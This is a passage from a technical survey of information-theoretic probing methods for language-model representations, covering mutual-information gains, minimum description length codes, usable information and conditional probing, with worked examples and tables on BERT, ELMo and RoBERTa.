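| Telugu | 3.64 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.30 |

Here the estimated gain over fastText is positive in every language. It is largest in English, at 12% of the total entropy, and below 5% in five languages. Pimentel and colleagues write that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than the baseline. That understates the English result, since the gain of 0.55 bits is 16% of the 3.48 bits estimated with the fastText probe. The true gain could also be more than 12% of the total entropy. The fastText probe left a full bit of entropy unexplained, so a better probe on BERT's vectors could show a gain of as much as 22%.

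### How a gain can come out negative

A negative gain is impossible in theory, yet the tagging table has six of them. The experimenter cannot compute the two conditional entropies in the definition and substitutes the cross-entropies of two probes, each of which is too high by its own KL divergence:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}.$$

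The estimated gain falls below zero when the BERT probe's error in predicting the true probabilities exceeds the control probe's error by more than the true gain. In Turkish, the error on BERT must exceed the error on fastText by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, and say they have no remedy.

Small training sets can't fully explain the negative gains, because Marathi has the fewest training tokens and a positive gain, while Finnish has over 160,000 and a negative one. Multilingual BERT's representations of Finnish and Turkish words may be harder to learn from than fastText vectors made for those languages, but the experiments do not test this.

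The formula also weakens the argument for using the most powerful probe. A better probe always improves the estimate of a single mutual information, but the estimated gain is the difference between two such estimates, so improving only one probe can move it further from the true gain. Since neither divergence can be measured, nobody can tell whether an estimated gain of 0.16 bits is too high or too low.

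### Zhu and Rudzicz's defence of the dichotomy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang. They rearranged the cross-entropy as

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

They argue that, since $H(T)$ is fixed, a probe's cross-entropy can be low either because the representation carries a lot of information or because the probe has learned the task well and so has a small KL divergence. They take these to be the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate.

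This defence doesn't work for a single score. If the vectors carried no information about the tags, even a probe with zero divergence would have a cross-entropy of $H(T)$, the same as guessing from the tags' frequencies. A cross-entropy of 0.23 bits in English therefore means that the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits of information, however well or badly the probe learned. The defence does work for comparisons between two representations. If BERT's probe does better than fastText's, or a trained encoder's does better than an untrained one's, the cause may be a difference in information or in how closely each probe approached the true probabilities. The negative gains show that the second cause can outweigh the first, and most probing papers draw their conclusions from such comparisons.

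Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. They measure both in cross-entropy, subtracting the score on the real task from the score on the control. They then derive how far each difference departs from the information it is meant to estimate. For the control task the error is

$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_{\theta_c}) + \text{constant},$$

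and for the control function it is

$$\Delta_p = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\phi) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,q_{\phi_c}),$$

where the subscript $c$ marks the probe trained on the control. In both cases the error is small if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well. With ideal randomisation, they conclude, the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms.

Ideal randomisation here means that the control labels are independent of the vectors. In Hewitt and Liang's design, the labels depend on the vectors, because each word type keeps its label and the type can be identified from the vector. This is how their probes did far better than guessing. Selective and unselective probes differ in how well they fit the control labels, and the proof of equivalence assumes that this difference does not exist.

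The experiments give the claim little support either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained perceptrons on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using over 10,000 configurations, and ranked them by each criterion. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean that two criteria rank the configurations identically, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

| Language | Selectivity in accuracy, gain in cross-entropy | Control task: accuracy, cross-entropy | Control function: accuracy, cross-entropy |
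|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They write that the two criteria "highly agree", on the grounds that the correlations in the left-hand column are on par with the others, but all of these correlations are close to zero. Even with the same control, a ranking by accuracy barely correlates with a ranking by cross-entropy. The theory concerns both criteria measured in cross-entropy, and they did not report that correlation. Belinkov's review repeats the conclusion more strongly, calling the criteria "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically", but these numbers do not support that.

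The two criteria agree better on broader patterns. Smaller probes and a little weight decay tended to score better on both, and a hidden layer of 40 to 80 units often scored better than none. This need not contradict the advice to use the most accurate probe, because Pimentel and colleagues did not propose the gain as a way of choosing probes. They chose the probes for BERT and the control separately, each for the lowest cross-entropy. Choosing one configuration for both by the largest gain also rewards doing badly on the control.

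### The authors' own way out

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make a sentence's syntax easier to extract, even though it adds no syntactic information. Similarly, shuffling a photograph's pixels by a fixed rule preserves its information but makes a face in it harder to recognise. They therefore call on researchers to define ease of extraction formally and pursue it. They argue that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a perceptron with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if the layer is large enough.

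*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats information content and ease of extraction as "different objects". Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) had already moved towards this distinction in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They criticise the 2020 account, which they co-wrote, for describing only the limit of unlimited data and computation, where there would be no point in using a pre-trained model. They propose instead to measure what a learner can extract after a limited number of examples. By that measure, processing a sentence with BERT can add information.

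## Measuring description length instead of accuracy

Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to use, so it cannot distinguish a trained encoder from an untrained one when both preserve the whole sentence. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed another information-theoretic measure that also accounts for the probe. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the representations but no trained probe. Labels that follow from the representations by a simple rule take few bits to send, because the rule is short or can be learned from a few examples.

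### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

A sender has the representations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A receiver has only the representations. If both also had the same trained probe $p$, the sender could use a code of length

$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

give or take one bit for the whole dataset. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 90%, one bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the examples. Without any probe, the sender can use a uniform code, which spends $\log_2 K$ bits on each label when there are $K$ possible labels.

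The receiver has no labels to train the probe with, so the sender must send the probe too. The description length, or codelength, is the number of bits needed to send both the probe and the labels. If the codelength excluded the probe, a probe that had memorised every label would reduce it to zero.

### The variational code

The obvious method is to send the probe's weights $\theta^*$ first and then the labels:

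$$L^{\text{2-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Transmitting a neural network's weights directly takes far too many bits. The probe in Voita and Titov's main tagging experiment takes vectors of 1,024 numbers, has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and chooses among 45 tags, which makes about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits. The uniform code, which uses no probe, takes 5.2 million bits for all the labels in the training set.

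The variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Before the transmission, sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, instead of a single value for each weight, and this distribution is wide where the exact value hardly matters. The codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}}_\beta = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{probe}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

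The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It is zero if $\beta$ equals the prior, and grows as training moves the weights away from the prior or fixes them more precisely. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels, where $L_{p_\theta}$ is the code length $L_p$ from above for a probe with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the sum, so a more complex probe shortens the total code only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights.

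Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for hidden layers small enough to make a perceptron selective. The variational code instead includes the probe's size in the score. Voita and Titov used a version by Louizos and colleagues whose prior favours removing whole units, so the experimenter can also inspect the pruned network after training.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, conveys the probe without sending any weights.

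1. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its initial random weights, the training procedure and a division of the dataset into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure with the same random numbers, so they get identical probes.
4. The sender encodes the next block with that probe. Both then train again on the enlarged set of labels, and so on until the receiver has all of them.

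If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights learned from the first $t_i$ examples, the codelength is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Voita and Titov put 0.1% of the data in the first block. Each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the amount sent so far, so the sender encodes the last half of the labels with a probe trained on the first half. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes its code longer. Zhang and Bowman had cut the annotated data to 10% and 1% to expose the weakness of untrained encoders. The online code length combines a probe's results at all training set sizes in one number.

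One can estimate the probe's share of an online codelength by subtracting the final probe's cross-entropy on the whole dataset. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, on which both codes draw, interpret the difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this idea a formal basis by proving that a closely related quantity is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, measured relative to the weights that the same training algorithm tends to produce. The probe's share of the codelength therefore depends on how one trains the probe as well as on what the trained probe computes.

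### Real tags and random labels

Voita and Titov first repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with random labels for word types. They used ELMo and deliberately started from the large, unselective perceptron described above. Their results are below, with codelengths in kbits. The last column gives the number of units left in the two hidden layers after pruning.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code | Hidden units left |
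|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lexical) | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 | 33 and 49 |
| 0 (lexical) | Random | 96.3 | 267 | 302 | 214 and 137 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 | 55 and 35 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9 | 470 | 515 | 272 and 260 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 | 75 and 41 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4 | 612 | 717 | 308 and 481 |

Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the codelength. The training set has 950,028 labels, so the uniform code takes $950{,}028 \times \log_2 45$, or about 5,217,000 bits. The online code for real tags on layer 1 takes 96 kbits, which matches the reported compression of 53.06 if a kbit is 1,024 bits. The online code uses about a tenth of a bit per real tag and just over half a bit per random label, compared with 5.5 bits per label for the uniform code.

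On layer 1, the probe is only 5.6 points less accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. Much of this difference is already visible in the error rates, which are 2.5% for the real tags and 8.1% for the random labels. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but they still take almost twice as many bits. Voita and Titov conclude that on this layer description length "is correct, accuracy is not".

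That conclusion goes too far. Layer 0 carries no context, which a probe sometimes needs to predict the real tags but never needs to predict the random labels. With enough annotated data, a probe should therefore do better on the random labels, and the accuracies correctly reflect this. The codelengths measure how much the probe had to learn to reach those accuracies.

Any code for the random labels must also be long, whatever the representation. The experimenter drew the labels independently of the vectors, so a corpus with $V$ word types and a label entropy of $H(C)$ bits per type requires at least $V \cdot H(C)$ bits on average. With 40,000 types and 4 bits each, for example, the minimum is 160,000 bits (156 kbits), more than the real tags take on layer 1. Blier and Ollivier prove that practically no compression is possible when labels are drawn afresh for every example. The chance that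 any code saves more than 11 bits on the whole dataset is below one in a thousand.

The short description length of the real tags is more informative, and it arises because the probe can generalise between words with similar vectors. But the probe can already do this on layer 0, so, as with selectivity, a gap between real and random labels is not evidence that the layers above have learned parts of speech.

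### Trained and untrained encoders

To answer that question, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with Tenney and colleagues' untrained version, which has random orthonormal matrices above the trained lexical layer, on seven edge-probing tasks. Each cell in the next table gives the results for the lexical layer, the untrained layer 1 and the trained layer 1, in that order. The percentage in brackets, calculated from the published figures, is the share of the trained layer's improvement over the lexical layer that the untrained layer also achieved.

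| Task | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kbits) | Variational code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 (68%) | 462 / 294 / 192 (62%) | 483 / 273 / 209 (77%) |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 (16%) | 1149 / 1081 / 570 (12%) | 1181 / 877 / 603 (53%) |
| Dependency labels | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 (72%) | 175 / 106 / 74 (68%) | 158 / 103 / 80 (71%) |
| Named entities | 92.3 / 93.5 / 95.0 (44%) | 40 / 35 / 27 (38%) | 40 / 34 / 27 (46%) |
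| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 (31%) | 381 / 365 / 212 (9%) | 411 / 306 / 228 (57%) |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 (27%) | 60 / 65 / 51 (negative) | 57.4 / 54.5 / 50.3 (41%) |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8 / 69.1 / 75.2 (69%) | 15.9 / 11.8 / 8.8 (58%) | 11.5 / 9.7 / 8.0 (51%) |

Trained layer 1 has a shorter code than the untrained layer on every task, under both codes, but it is less clear that description length reveals a difference that accuracy had hidden. On part-of-speech tags, the untrained layer's online code is about one and a half times as long as the trained layer's, while its error rate is about twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%). Accuracy and the online code also give similar shares on most tasks when measured from the lexical layer, so much of accuracy's apparent failure comes from reading it without a baseline.

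Voita and Titov state that the untrained model gains at most half as much from context as the trained model. Measured in bits, however, it gains more than half as much on part-of-speech tags and dependency labels under both codes. They seem to have compared compression ratios, which magnify differences between short codes. Even by that measure, the untrained layer's gain on part-of-speech tags is 59% of the trained model's under the variational code.

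Some of their other general statements have exceptions. On coreference, the variational code for layer 2 is slightly shorter with the untrained encoder (54.3 kbits) than with the trained one (56.8). The online code for the same task is longer on the untrained layers than on the lexical layer, though they write that both codes are shorter on the untrained layers. The trained layer 2 has slightly shorter online codes than layer 1 for named entities and relations, so it is not always worse.

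The two codes differ most on constituents and semantic roles. On constituents, the untrained layer achieves 12% of the saving under the online code and 53% under the variational code, probably because the variational probe learned more from the untrained vectors. Its accuracy on the untrained layer 1 was 81.4%, against 77.6% for the ordinary probe, although it did slightly worse on the trained layer. The same happened with semantic roles. The ordinary probe used dropout and stopped early, while Voita and Titov trained the variational one without dropout for at least 200 passes over the data. The untrained encoder's small saving under the online code may therefore be partly due to a fault in the probe's training.

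The size of a pruned probe is a poor way to tell trained encoders from untrained ones. For dependency labels, the pruned probe had hidden layers of 38 and 85 units on the trained layer 1, compared with 40 and 98 on the untrained layer 1. For relations between nouns, the probe on the untrained layer was slightly smaller. Probe size differed greatly only between real and random labels. With random labels, the probe has to store a label for every word.

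The codelengths of the two untrained layers were nearly the same on every task. Voita and Titov say this illustrates that the training objective determines how representations change from layer to layer. But Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM lost about 3 points of tagging accuracy between its first and second layers. The similar codelengths may come from the orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, rather than from the absence of training.

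### Whether the experimenter still has to choose a probe

Voita and Titov claim that their method needs no search for probe settings. To test this, they repeated the control-task experiment with ten perceptrons, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On ELMo's lexical layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real tags with eight of the ten perceptrons, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Random seeds also affected codelength less than accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another the order was reversed (97.38% against 97.48%). The layers' codelengths were clearly different.

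The rankings were stable, but the codelengths were not always. On layer 1, the online code for the real tags varied only from 87 to 96 kbits, while the code for the random labels varied from 477 to 790 kbits and was longest for the smallest probes, which memorise badly. The ratio between the two codes therefore ranged from about 5.4 to 8.8, depending on the probe's hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity depends on the probe in the same way.

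All ten probes were also perceptrons, trained in the same way on the same dataset. Belinkov writes description length as $\mathrm{MDL}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, with the same four arguments as accuracy. With either code, the result depends on the probe $g$ and the number of labels. It also depends on a prior for the variational code and on a schedule of blocks for the online code.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a probe's description length depends on the prior over its weights, and that one can "hack" the prior to give certain probes shorter descriptions. This is clearly possible in principle, because weights take fewer bits to encode when they are more likely under the prior. It is less certain how much this matters in practice, since Blier and Ollivier got similar codelengths when they tried several Gaussian priors on image classifiers.

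The same experiments raise a larger doubt about the variational code. The best variational code took 22.2 kbits to send the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits, while the best online code took 4.10 kbits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the variational code took 89.0 kbits and the online code 45.3. Each code gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the labels, and the variational bound was very loose here. Given these results, Voita and Titov call the agreement between their own two codes "rather surprising" and suggest that the earlier result was due to the particular variational method.

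*Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) points out that sending labels in blocks gives an upper bound on the length of the ideal online code, in which both parties would retrain after every label. The excess depends on how the labels are divided into blocks. In the tagging experiment, the first 0.1% of the labels took about 5 kbits under the uniform code. A first block of 1% would have needed 51 kbits, more than half of the whole 96-kbit code for layer 1. The first block takes the same number of bits for every representation, so making it longer makes the representations look more alike.

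A short first block also has a disadvantage, since the next probe must learn from very few examples. The dataset for relations between nouns has 6,851 training examples and 19 labels, so 0.1% of it is about seven examples. A large network can overfit such a block and then predict the next one confidently but inaccurately, which adds many bits to the code. Blier and Ollivier saw this on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 examples, one network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code did, but it needed 5,000 examples before its total code length was also shorter.

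The codelength also depends on how both parties retrain. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) compared retraining on growing blocks with updating one network in small batches while replaying earlier examples. On image datasets, updating with replay generally gave shorter codes for the same amount of computation. They also adjusted each network's confidence as the labels arrived, because overconfidence lengthens the code even when it does not change the predicted label. A long codelength can therefore come from a poorly calibrated probe rather than a poor representation.

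The codelength in the tagging experiment may also leave out data that the receiver needs. Voita and Titov stopped training their ordinary probes when the loss on a development set of 40,117 labels no longer improved. If they did the same for the online code, as their description suggests, the receiver must already have those labels, which the codelength does not include. The development set has about forty times as many labels as the first block.

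The most serious published objection to description length is that its ranking of representations can depend on the number of labelled examples, $n$. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of examples used to train it. The online codelength is the area under this curve from zero to $n$. If one representation allows faster learning but another allows lower loss in the end, the curves cross, and the ranking depends on where $n$ falls.

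One of their examples compares two representations for predicting the parity of a hidden selection of bits, that is, whether the number of ones among them is even or odd. One representation is a noisy copy of the answer and the other is the raw string of bits. A probe can use the noisy copy immediately, but the noise limits its accuracy. The raw bits are useless at first, but with enough examples a probe can learn which bits matter and make no errors. Description length is therefore shorter for the noisy copy on small datasets and for the raw bits on large ones.

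The same reversal occurred on part-of-speech tags with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues used the same probe and settings as Voita and Titov, and varied only the amount of data. With 461 examples, the code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1. With 474,838 examples, the code for layer 1 was 43% shorter. Layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 2 at both sizes. They averaged over several samples because codelengths on small datasets vary a great deal with the order of the examples.

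The dependence on $n$ also determines how much the measure reflects effort. Under strong assumptions that neural networks do not usually meet, Blier and Ollivier report that the codelength for a model with $d$ parameters approaches

$$n\,H(T \mid R) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n,$$

in the notation of the previous section, apart from a term that stays bounded. The first part is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vectors, and the second is the cost of learning. With $d = 1{,}000$, the cost of learning is about 5 bits per label for a thousand labels, but only a hundredth of a bit per label for a million. The more data there is, the closer the codelength per label comes to $H(T \mid R)$, which is equal for all encoders that preserve the sentence. Description length can separate such encoders only because datasets are finite, so a codelength means little unless the number of labels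 accompanies it.

Codelengths still allow a fair comparison of two representations for the amount of data used, if the labels, their order and the probe are the same. But they do not support a claim that one layer encodes parts of speech better than another unless the claim specifies that amount.

A single probe architecture may suit one representation better than another. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) used a Bayesian measure closely related to description length to choose among linear probes and perceptrons with one or two hidden layers. The best choice varied with the representation and the task. They warn that results from one fixed configuration may mislead.

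*Rissanen Data Analysis* addresses this problem while adding little to the code length. The sender trains several kinds of model, uses whichever gives the shortest code for the next block, and tells the receiver which one it used. With four kinds of probe and the ten blocks that follow the first in Voita and Titov's schedule, this would add 20 bits to a code of nearly 100,000. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, developed a similar method for image encoders. Their code combines the predictions of several probes and can move from simple to complex ones as data accumulates. The experimenter still has to decide which probes to include, but no longer has to guess which one fits.

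### Later uses

Description length sometimes fails to distinguish better models from worse ones. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, an encoder taken from a translation system. Better versions generally had shorter codes for constituent labels, but code lengths were indistinguishable among versions with cross-entropies between 1.9 and 2.5. The paper also notes that the method needs labels from a fixed set of categories, so researchers cannot apply it directly to a probe that predicts distances between words in a parse tree.

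Researchers continue to use the method mainly because it is supposed to give stable results. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to probe for phonological features and reports compression to compare models and properties.

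Comparing compression between properties requires care, because the uniform code is a weak baseline when some labels are much more common than others. If there are two labels and 90% of the examples have the same one, a code that ignores the vectors uses only 0.47 bits per label, compared with one bit for the uniform code. The first code therefore achieves a compression of more than 2 without using the representation. Dividing the entropy of the labels by the codelength per label would remove this advantage.

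Papers now also differ in their training schedules. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cite Voita and Titov's method but describe an online code that updates the probe at every step, whereas Voita and Titov retrain it on blocks of doubling size. The two schedules can give different codelengths for the same vectors and labels.

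## Other measures of how easily a property can be extracted

Besides description length, researchers have proposed several definitions of how easily a property can be extracted. They differ mainly in whether they limit the kind of probe, its complexity, or the number of labelled examples.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Real readers lack that power, so Xu and colleagues define information relative to a limited family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $T$ that remains for someone who has the representation $R$ is

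$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](t)\big],$$

where $f[r](t)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to label $t$ for the vector $r$. The infimum is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

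$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without the vector. The family $\mathcal{V}$ must include predictors that ignore the vector, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose a vector consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the word is a verb exactly when the numbers differ. The vector has one bit of mutual information with the tag. Its usable information for linear probes is zero, because no linear probe has a lower average loss than one that always gives both tags a probability of 50%. If the next layer adds a third number that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, the usable information rises to one bit. Mutual information cannot rise this way, because its definition already allows for any computation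 on the original vector.

Processing can therefore create usable information even without training. In this example, a layer with enough random non-linear units would also let a linear probe separate the four possible vectors, in line with Cover's theorem.

Usable information also depends on direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a function may be easy to compute but hard to invert, so $R$ can be very useful for predicting $T$ even when $T$ is of little use for predicting $R$. The paper adds that a representation may encode a property in a highly non-linear form, so that it has high mutual information with the property but low usable information for linear predictors.

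Limiting the family makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, an estimate from $n$ examples has, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, an error of at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. Both terms typically halve when the number of examples quadruples. The bound is loose for very flexible families, so the guarantee is weakest for the large probes needed to estimate mutual information.

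Their experiments did not involve language. The main one used data generated from trees of 7 to 20 related variables, and they tried to reconstruct each tree from the information between pairs of variables. In one simulation, a family of Gaussian predictors needed only about 100 samples to recover the tree, and the trees were much more accurate than those built from estimates of mutual information. An experiment with videos of moving digits is closer to the problem of injective encoders. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to determine their order. Usable information, computed with a family of image-predicting networks, still recovered the order of frames less than nine apart.

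A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. In another of their experiments, they trained networks to produce features from which one family of predictors could learn as little as possible about a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Predictors from other families usually extracted more. Likewise, a multilayer perceptron may extract a property even when linear probes score low.

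### A case in which the measures disagree

In an invented corpus, half the tokens are nouns and half are verbs. Words that are always nouns or always verbs make up 76% of the tokens. The other 24% are words like "run", each of which is a noun half the time. An experimenter trains linear probes on two representations, with enough data to find the best one for each. Every test word also occurs in the training data.

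Representation K has one coordinate per word type, so it identifies the word but contains no information about its context. Representation C is a single number, a noisy copy of the tag that is correct for 90% of tokens, regardless of the word.

The probe on K gets all the unambiguous tokens and half of the ambiguous ones right, for an accuracy of 88%. The probe on C follows the noisy copy and gets 90%. The control task labels each word type "noun" or "verb" at random with equal probability. K identifies every word, so its probe scores 100%. If there are many word types, C contains almost no information about the random labels, so its probe scores about 50%.

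The tags have one bit of entropy each. With K, no uncertainty remains for 76% of the tokens and one bit remains for each of the others, an average of 0.24 bits per token. With C, every prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about 0.47 bits per token.

| Representation | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
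| K (word identity) | 88% | 100% | −12 points | 0.76 bits |
| C (noisy copy of the tag) | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 0.53 bits |

C scores higher on accuracy and selectivity, and K scores higher on usable information. The probe on K makes all its mistakes on ambiguous words, where it gives each of the two possible tags a probability of 50%. For all other words, it gives the correct tag a probability of 100%. This improves its log loss but not its accuracy. If C's copy of the tag were right for only 87% of the tokens, K would also score one point higher on accuracy, but C would still score 49 points higher on selectivity.

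Someone who wants to know whether a network uses context to tell nouns from verbs will be more interested in C than in K, even though C has less usable information. C helps with exactly the words K leaves undecided. A probe given both vectors has 0.13 bits more usable information than a probe given K alone.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this addition directly. For a baseline $B$, such as context-free word vectors, they define the conditional usable information

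$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R).$$

To estimate it, the experimenter trains one probe on the baseline vector joined to the layer's vector, and another on the baseline vector joined to zeros. In the usual comparison with a baseline, the experimenter trains the first probe on the layer's vector alone, so a layer scores lower for discarding information that was in the baseline. In the invented case, with K as the baseline, C scores −0.23 bits in the usual comparison and 0.13 bits in the conditional one.

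Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to predict five properties from ELMo and RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT with twelve contextual layers. Their baseline for both models was layer 0, which contains context-free word vectors. The table shows the gain over layer 0, in bits, for selected RoBERTa layers, calculated from the losses Hewitt and colleagues published.

| RoBERTa layer | Part of speech, usual comparison | Part of speech, conditional | Dependency label, usual comparison | Dependency label, conditional |
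|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.763 | 0.812 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

In the usual comparison, part-of-speech information peaks at layer 4 and falls by 0.044 bits by layer 12. When the probe also receives layer 0, the fall over the same layers is only 0.007 bits. The deeper layers therefore lose mostly information that layer 0 already supplies, and the information they add to layer 0 remains linearly accessible almost to the end. For dependency labels, three quarters of the decline remains when the probe also receives layer 0. For named entities and sentiment, including layer 0 barely changes the pattern across layers.

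The method is also relevant to the dispute about ELMo's layers. Hewitt and Liang had suggested that layer 1 might have higher part-of-speech accuracy than layer 2 because word identity is easier to extract from it. In the usual comparison, layers 1 and 2 gain 0.20 and 0.16 bits over layer 0 on coarse part-of-speech tags. The conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so layer 1's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Easier access to word identity thus explains about half of the lead, though the figures are too coarsely rounded to give a precise share.

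In theory, giving the probe another vector cannot increase the remaining uncertainty, since the probe could ignore it. In practice, adding layer 0 to layer 8 of RoBERTa raised the loss on named entities from 0.168 to 0.171 bits, so training did not always find the best linear probe. This error is small compared with the decline that conditioning removes for parts of speech, but differences of a few thousandths of a bit between layers mean little.

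Conditioning on word vectors doesn't show whether training produced a layer's contribution. An untrained LSTM also adds information about neighbouring words to a context-free vector, so a positive conditional score must still be compared with that of an untrained encoder. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property. They don't claim to know the right family, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory.

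*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the method in two ways. First, the researcher declares in advance what information serves as the baseline, choosing it to suit the scientific question, and it need not be a layer of the model. Second, the paper adds a ceiling for the score, based on how well the property can be predicted from the full input.

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* trains many probes of different complexity and keeps all the results, rather than reporting one result for a fixed family of probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form the Pareto frontier. Pimentel and colleagues argue that accuracy and simplicity are each useless as the only goal, because choosing purely for accuracy measures what the sentence contains, while choosing purely for simplicity favours vectors that make the word's identity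 obvious.

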